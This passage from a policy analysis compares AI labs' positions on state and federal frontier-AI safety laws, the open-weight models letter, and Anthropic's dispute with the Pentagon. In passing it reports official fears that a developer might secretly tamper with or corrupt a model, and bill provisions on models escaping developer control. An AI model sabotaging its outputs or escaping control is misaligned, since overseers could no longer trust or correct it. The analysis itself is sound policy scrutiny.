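- Hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their safety plans and obey most of the law's other rules.
- Have outsiders evaluate the models themselves at least every 120 days.

The Massachusetts evaluations are new, and would give an evaluator access to the company's most capable models and the unredacted versions of its safety documents. The evaluator would independently assess each catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, then publish a report stating any disagreement with the company's claims. An Illinois auditor could pass a lab that faithfully followed a weak plan, while a Massachusetts evaluator could tell the public that the same lab's models were dangerous.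 The state could not use that finding to stop the lab from developing AI, so the provision would work mainly through publicity.

The evaluators may not be fully independent. The company would choose and pay them unless the state found another source of money, and few companies would be large enough to need them. An evaluator who hoped to be rehired might be reluctant to criticise. The amendment tries to address this by banning payments that depend on the result, requiring evaluators to disclose their funding, and telling the attorney general to set standards for them and look into pooled funding.

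Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, summarising a report in The Information, puts AI safety groups on Anthropic's side and OpenAI and Google on the other. Anthropic has some commercial reason to support the proposal. Its own safety policy already promised risk reports every three to six months, so it would have less new work to do than a competitor that had never written one. The evaluations would still be a real burden, because Anthropic would have to open its best models to outsiders about three times a year and let them publish their findings.

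One of OpenAI's two main objections is that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks lawmakers are worried about. Defenders as well as attackers can use AI to find software flaws, so a delay of a few weeks may leave systems exposed. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He says the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

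The other objection is that states should have the same rules. Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". In August, OpenAI wrote to the lawmakers negotiating the bill and asked them to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The differences are already a nuisance, since a lab has 15 days to report most serious incidents to California but 72 hours to report to New York. If each state designed its own evaluation, safety staff could spend time answering similar questions from several groups of outside evaluators instead of testing models. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this argument, because it said when it endorsed SB 53 that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, and the federal bill it has drafted would override some state laws.

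The objection about delay is weaker, because the amendment doesn't require a lab to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model. The deadlines depend on the calendar and on the company's risk reports, so a lab could release a cybersecurity model and have it evaluated months later. OpenAI could fairly answer that the staff who help evaluators are often the same people who prepare a release, and that lawyers may want to see a favourable report first. But in September OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory independent assessment and for evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A compulsory check before release would delay a defensive model more directly than anything in the Massachusetts amendment. This suggests that OpenAI cares more about having one set of rules than about avoiding outside evaluation.

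The proposal may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House had passed its own version of the economic development bill, without AI rules, by 148 votes to 2, and that six lawmakers have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. One of the six is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the rules in her original proposal, would also have to accept them.

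The bill was still stuck on 3 December. Lisinski (2026) reported in *Lower your expectations* that any bill that doesn't reach Healey by 5 January 2027 will expire, and that the House majority leader doubts lawmakers will finish all the bills in negotiation. The House's chief budget negotiator has said much the same, though the Senate's is optimistic. Even if the economic development bill passes, the negotiators could drop the AI rules to get a deal on the rest.

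### Did Anthropic help pass the laws or help thin them?

| Bill | Main safety duty | Outside check | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yearly audit | Said benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed |
| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | None | Endorsed | Registered no position |
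| New York RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | None | Critical at first, supported the final version | Supported the final version |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yearly audit from 2028 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal, in negotiation | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report on risks every 180 days | Yearly audit and an evaluation at least every 120 days, from 2027 | Supports | Opposes; prefers the Illinois law |

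None of the bills after SB 1047, as enacted or as passed by the Massachusetts Senate, would stop a lab from releasing a model because it was too dangerous. People who consider that power the most important part of a safety law have good reason to say that Anthropic helped the states settle for less. It asked for a weaker SB 1047, gave the result only lukewarm support, and then praised a replacement with no audits and much smaller fines. If the only lab asking for regulation calls a weak law a solid start, a governor has little reason to sign a stronger one.

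This argument holds only if a stronger law was possible. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that resembled what labs already did had become law. That fits the view that Anthropic supported the best law that could pass. It fits the critics' view nearly as well, since modest bills may pass because they are the only ones labs support. An enthusiastic letter from Anthropic in August 2024 might have made it harder for Newsom to veto SB 1047, but it probably wouldn't have changed his mind, because OpenAI, Google and Meta would still have opposed the bill, and he objected to a feature that Anthropic liked.

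Since 2024 Anthropic has moved from asking for weaker rules to asking for stronger ones. In its August 2024 letter, it said that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once labs knew more about what worked, and it supported the Massachusetts evaluations almost exactly two years later. The shift fits that timeline, though it could also be opportunism, since Anthropic now has more safety staff and procedures to advertise. The thin laws haven't prevented stricter ones from following, except perhaps in New York. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and the Massachusetts Senate started from similar rules and added evaluations.

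On balance, Anthropic made SB 1047 weaker, had an unknown effect on the wording of SB 53, and probably helped keep audits in the Illinois legislation. The Massachusetts bill is a better test of how much its support matters, because Anthropic is asking for mandatory evaluations, which OpenAI and Google are trying to stop. If the evaluations become law, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic succeeds only when it asks for little. If they fail, the reason may have little to do with AI, since about a dozen bills are stuck in the same legislature.

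## How did the labs split over federal AI law in the United States?

Congress can override the laws in California, New York and Illinois by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Most large AI companies want preemption because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. Anthropic says it would accept preemption only in exchange for a strong federal law, so much of the argument among the labs has been about how strong that law should be.

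### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them.

The industry largely favoured the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to approve the moratorium, and NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce supported it publicly. They had a reasonable case, because a lab sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. State legislators had also introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, and a start-up can't afford lawyers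 to follow them all.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the clause in the New York Times on 5 June. He called a ten-year ban on state AI rules "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He wanted Congress to make labs publish how they test their models for serious risks, and said such a law could replace the states' rules.

Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill without Democratic votes but required every clause to affect federal spending. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition on broadband money for the states. Late in June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and add exceptions for laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

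That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz also voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. The opposition mattered because Republicans could lose only three of their own senators in the vote on the whole bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the clause, and so had 17 Republican governors, who were harder for Republican senators to ignore than an AI company was. Blackburn worried mainly about children and about Tennessee's musicians, whom a state law protects from AI imitations. Catastrophic risk, Anthropic's main subject, had little to do with the clause's removal.

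The Senate would probably have voted the same way if Amodei had said nothing. His article let opponents point to a frontier lab that was willing to accept state laws, but there is no sign that it changed any senator's mind.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and New York and Illinois both enacted their safety laws afterwards.

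### Money for candidates

The companies and their investors also began spending on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants a single, light national standard for AI. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI was not a donor. The network's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups.

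In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safety rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run the group. The donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had already raised, but it gave candidates who supported regulation a wealthy backer from inside the industry. It also gave Anthropic's critics another reason to suspect that the company was trying to buy rules that suited it.

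### The letter on open-weight models

In July 2026 the labs also divided over whether the federal government should restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and that there was growing speculation that the Trump administration might introduce restrictions.

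OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side at first. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published on 22 July, reported that both companies were wary of open models and noted that labs selling closed models stand to gain if the government scrutinises open ones more closely. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, called this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

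Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral. They asked policymakers for three main things:

- More computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools.
- No "premature restrictions on open models" that would reduce competition or push innovation abroad.
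- Care not to treat all distillation as theft. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which developers often do legitimately but which a rival can also use to copy a closed model.

The signatories admitted that nobody can take back a model's weights after release. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that releasing weights openly lets more people find and fix a model's flaws.

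OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories of the letter supporting open-weight AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Friday that he wanted America to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, according to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. The next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed OpenAI among 32 signatories. By Monday Google and SpaceX had signed too, and Anthropic was the only major lab that hadn't, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy of the letter.

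Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks OpenAI and Google reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. That seems likely, given how quickly they signed. While three leading labs had not signed, each could pass as one of several closed-model companies with the same commercial interest. Each new signature made the remaining absences more conspicuous, until Sacks could write that the whole tech industry supported open-source AI "save for Anthropic".

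Signing also required OpenAI to give up very little. The letter opposed "premature" restrictions without specifying which ones, and it did not mention compulsory testing. In September OpenAI asked Congress to require evaluations before release. The rush of signatures is therefore better evidence that companies dislike being the last holdout than of what they think.

Anthropic had refused to sign, and on 27 July Amodei explained why in a company post. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would do nothing about his main fears. One was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, which it could do in secret without releasing them. The other was that somebody would use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which legitimate American businesses were unlikely to do.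 He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had argued mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei argued from biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus long before anyone could produce and distribute a vaccine. Both could be right about their own field, which is a good reason to test models for each danger separately.

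The critics still have a point about Anthropic's interests. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and a formally neutral testing rule would be harder on companies that do. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or switch it off, so a tester can be more lenient. Masnick complained in his headline that Anthropic wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Constantin noted that Anthropic had made much the same argument on its own behalf six weeks earlier, after the federal government switched off its Fable 5 model.

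But neither Anthropic nor the signatories wanted a ban, so Anthropic's refusal to sign posed little risk to open-weight developers, at least on the question that had prompted the letter. It mattered more to the debate about testing, which was already under way in Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

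Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. Safety groups were unconvinced. Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. That is a serious objection to any preemption, even a generous one, because states were adding stronger requirements almost every year while Congress had passed no law on frontier safety.

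The sponsors came back on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and give developers more duties as they grow. The table summarises the main duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Dollar amounts are totals for the previous three years.

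| Developer | Who counts | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety plan and follow it; hire a yearly auditor; report confidentially on the risks of models used internally |
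| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Have a licensed evaluator judge whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The bill's evaluations of very large developers would go well beyond the Illinois audits. An evaluator would see unredacted records, recommend changes, and tell the Commerce Department whether the lab's response was good enough. It would need a licence and have to show it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the lab had ignored its warning. The licence matters a great deal because the bill would let people sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

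The test that evaluators would apply is harder to defend. They would accept a lab's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody knows how to estimate either reliably. A lab that expects its model to cure several diseases could use those benefits to justify a high chance of disaster, and an evaluator would have trouble proving it wrong.

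The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to identify the danger and say what would end the suspension, but the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. No state law gives officials a comparable power.

In return, the labs would get what the sponsors called a "uniform national standard" for openness, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. State attorneys general could request companies' reports and could sue over violations.

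The largest labs had already accepted parts of this bargain. OpenAI's September request to Congress also covered independent assessment, and in June Amodei had published an essay calling for compulsory outside testing and government power to block models that failed, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic thus differed on this issue from the trade associations, which had called even the Illinois audits premature.

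Sacks, by then a former adviser, opposed the whole approach. In August he called a federal AI agency "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He said models would wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, caught up, as Fortune (2026) reported. The warning about queues doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act very well, since its evaluators would work to a schedule and wouldn't have to approve each release. It fits OpenAI's request for evaluations before release better. The point about China is harder to dismiss. Amodei himself wrote in July that testing would have to be global to be effective, though he thought China might cooperate against biological weapons because it had as much to fear from them.

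The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and was still with them in September. Meanwhile, the Senate was holding bipartisan talks on a separate safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered that bill the most likely route to a law that year. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns about it. She had worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium in 2025.

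### Anthropic's own draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the two proposals differ mainly in who would decide and how fast.

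| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The commerce secretary issues an order, which takes effect on delivery | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court first |
| Evaluators | Need a licence and must meet federal standards | Certify themselves |
| Updating the rules | The Commerce Department can revise them | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
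| State laws on frontier safety | Overrides them | Overrides them, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least troublesome audit. An auditor with a licence would at least risk losing it. Anthropic was supporting official standards for evaluators in Massachusetts at the time, but its federal draft would probably have overridden them.

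Critics objected even more to the court procedure. The judge would have to decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluator, and consider how a blocking order would harm the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft included no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Under the draft, a failed test would not be enough to block a model, although the chief executive of the company proposing it had asked in June for governments to be able to block models that failed their tests.

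Anthropic had an understandable reason to be cautious. The administration that would receive any new power had already switched off Fable 5, and the president can fire a commerce secretary at will. A hostile or corrupt official could use an emergency order to punish a company, or threaten to. A court hearing makes such abuse harder, but if a model is about to help someone cause a disaster, waiting for a judge to weigh the evidence could make the order useless.

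Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the critics two days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the reply and argued with it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language, and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic had taken the risk threshold from California law and would revise the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

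Cimino said courts should act quickly to block a dangerous model, as they can when a workplace is dangerous, and agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz answered that the workplace comparison undermines the draft, because officials can get a temporary court order under workplace safety law without notifying the company. He would rather have the government stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards. Making emergency orders expire within days unless a judge confirmed them could protect companies from abuse under that system.

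Some critics went further and said the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That fairly describes its effect on the states, whose courts and legislatures would lose a power they now have, but it is less clearly true of the federal government. Cimino said the federal government would keep its national security powers and export controls, and the draft would still let people sue labs under ordinary state liability law. Hashim criticized the draft but thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape their developers' control, and the risks of automating AI research.

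The strongest defence of the draft is that Anthropic had to offer something to some members of Congress who, according to Cimino, were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also limit regulation. But three Republicans had already sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which combined preemption with licensed evaluators and emergency orders. Their support doesn't prove that the bill could pass, but it does suggest that Anthropic gave up those last two protections before it knew whether it had to.

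## What did Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms cost, and did rivals follow?

Anthropic has lost little by disagreeing with its peers about bills, but it lost more by refusing a customer's demand. In February 2026 it rejected a contract term that the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) wanted every AI supplier to accept. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and by September the military had moved nearly all its classified work to other companies' models.

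The industry had no joint statement on military AI, so Anthropic had no formal position to leave. The dispute still resembles a company breaking with the industry in favor of stricter limits, because the other labs accepted terms that Anthropic refused. Unlike in the fights over legislation, the extra limits would have applied mostly to the customer, the Pentagon.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

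In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

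That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

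Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly over reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet run such weapons safely, given the harm a mistake might do, and offered to work with the military on improving them. On surveillance, he objected to the law, which lets American agencies buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Agencies could learn only so much from these records when analysts had to read them, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anybody. A contract that allowed every lawful use would let the Pentagon use Claude this way.

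### The case for "all lawful uses"

The government held that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the military may do, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses takes part of that decision away from them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A commander has to know before an operation whether the software will be available.

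Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave two examples. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit.

The first example is weak because Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that operation, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. The second is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says in its statement on the designation that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It probably offered to make exceptions to be flexible. But a commander who has to phone a supplier for permission in an emergency is subject to something close to the veto Hegseth complained about.

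All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. The lawsuits were about what the government did beyond changing suppliers.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not contest, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended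 on it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. In it he warned that Anthropic might tamper with its models and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

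Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two procurement laws and challenges under the newer one go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin heard the other case, in California.

| Measure | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin called it unlawful retaliation and granted an injunction |
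| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Banned military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin found that he had no power to do this |
| Designation under the older law, 3 March | Kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion under a 2018 law, 3 March | Kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including contractors' work on them | The appeals court upheld it, 2 to 1 |

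Lin first blocked the measures on 26 March, while noting that the Pentagon remained free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence on sabotage strongly favoured Anthropic. After delivering a model to the military, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It still worried that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

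The appeals court was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgment. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military supplies during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that an unpredictable model might not work as the government wanted, while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September Katsas wrote for the majority, over Henderson's dissent, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

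Katsas's point about unpredictability is true, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

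### Who took Anthropic's side

Some of Anthropic's usual opponents supported it in court. ITI, TechNet, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association filed a joint brief, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Chamber of Progress joined civil-liberties groups in another. ITI was defending Anthropic about five months before Anthropic resigned from the association. The associations' members also sell to the government and were afraid that officials could do the same to them without a hearing, but the associations weren't endorsing limits on military AI. CCIA objected again when the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*).

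Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Their employers did not file one in the appeal, though Altman said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. The docket lists 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and former military leaders among Anthropic's other supporters. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

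OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon had agreed with OpenAI to the same two limits it was punishing Anthropic for seeking.

OpenAI's published wording is weaker than that. It allows all lawful uses, and it bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen this limit without OpenAI's consent. Anthropic's limit would have applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

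After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause to its contract that rules out "intentional" surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card". An agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners' messages can say the collection was unintentional. Brad Carson, whose political group gets money from Anthropic, also doubted that the contract excluded military spy agencies such as the NSA.

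OpenAI's limits are more modest than Anthropic's, but they may protect people better because OpenAI may be more able to enforce them. Anthropic couldn't enforce its own because it couldn't see how the military used Claude. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon's Classified Networks*, Altman told employees that OpenAI would build its own safeguards and that the government would not make it override a model's refusal.

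Amodei disagreed, calling OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a message to employees that leaked in March. He later apologised for the message. Contract documents released in September give some reason for doubt, because they show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", The Intercept (2026) reported. OpenAI says it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance. Neither side's account is easy to check, because there is no public data on how often the military's version refuses requests.

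Even less is known about the other labs' terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified systems, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had released almost no details about them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. The pages included OpenAI's contract for classified work but not Google's or xAI's. Since Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, Google and xAI presumably accepted one, perhaps with limits like OpenAI's, and no lab besides Anthropic is known to have refused.

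### Costs and gains

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, which Anthropic could afford to lose. The ban on dealing with contractors was much more dangerous, because many large companies sell something to the military. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its military-related revenue by 50 to 100% and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Anthropic made that forecast while trying to show a court that it faced serious harm, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the predicted loss.

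Anthropic did lose some business. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. By September, Anthropic had lost nearly all its military work. Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The appeals ruling may lead to more losses, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely.

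Anthropic also gained attention, and Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after the ban. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that it hadn't suffered much. But the valuation could have risen for other reasons, such as better models, so it is weak evidence of whether the refusal benefited Anthropic.

The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. In April the company offered agencies its new Mythos model for finding and fixing software flaws, and Amodei had what the company called constructive talks at the White House. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the NSA had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one branch of the department was apparently using an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers argued that the company couldn't be trusted.

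### What had changed by December 2026

The military now buys from several labs. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it, so the Pentagon might have made this change even if Anthropic had accepted its terms. The next lab that objects will have less bargaining power, because the military can switch to a competitor more quickly. There is no public sign that the Pentagon tightened its rules on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

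Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get its limits in writing, since the Pentagon needed a replacement and OpenAI had to show that it hadn't simply given in. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms. If other labs now have those terms, Anthropic's refusal has had some influence on military contracts across the industry, though the wording is weaker than Anthropic wanted.

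So far the legal results have mostly favoured the government. As in Yahoo's surveillance case, a company's resistance has given the government an appeals court precedent. Anthropic argues that the ruling lets officials punish any American company that refuses a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Lin's decision went against the government, but other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling. Congress is not known to have put either of Anthropic's two limits into law.

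## What predicts which company will break with the others?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell similar products, yet only Anthropic is known to have refused the Pentagon's terms. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why one company breaks with its peers. Most of their evidence comes from climate and trade policy, where they can compare hundreds of companies instead of a handful of AI labs.

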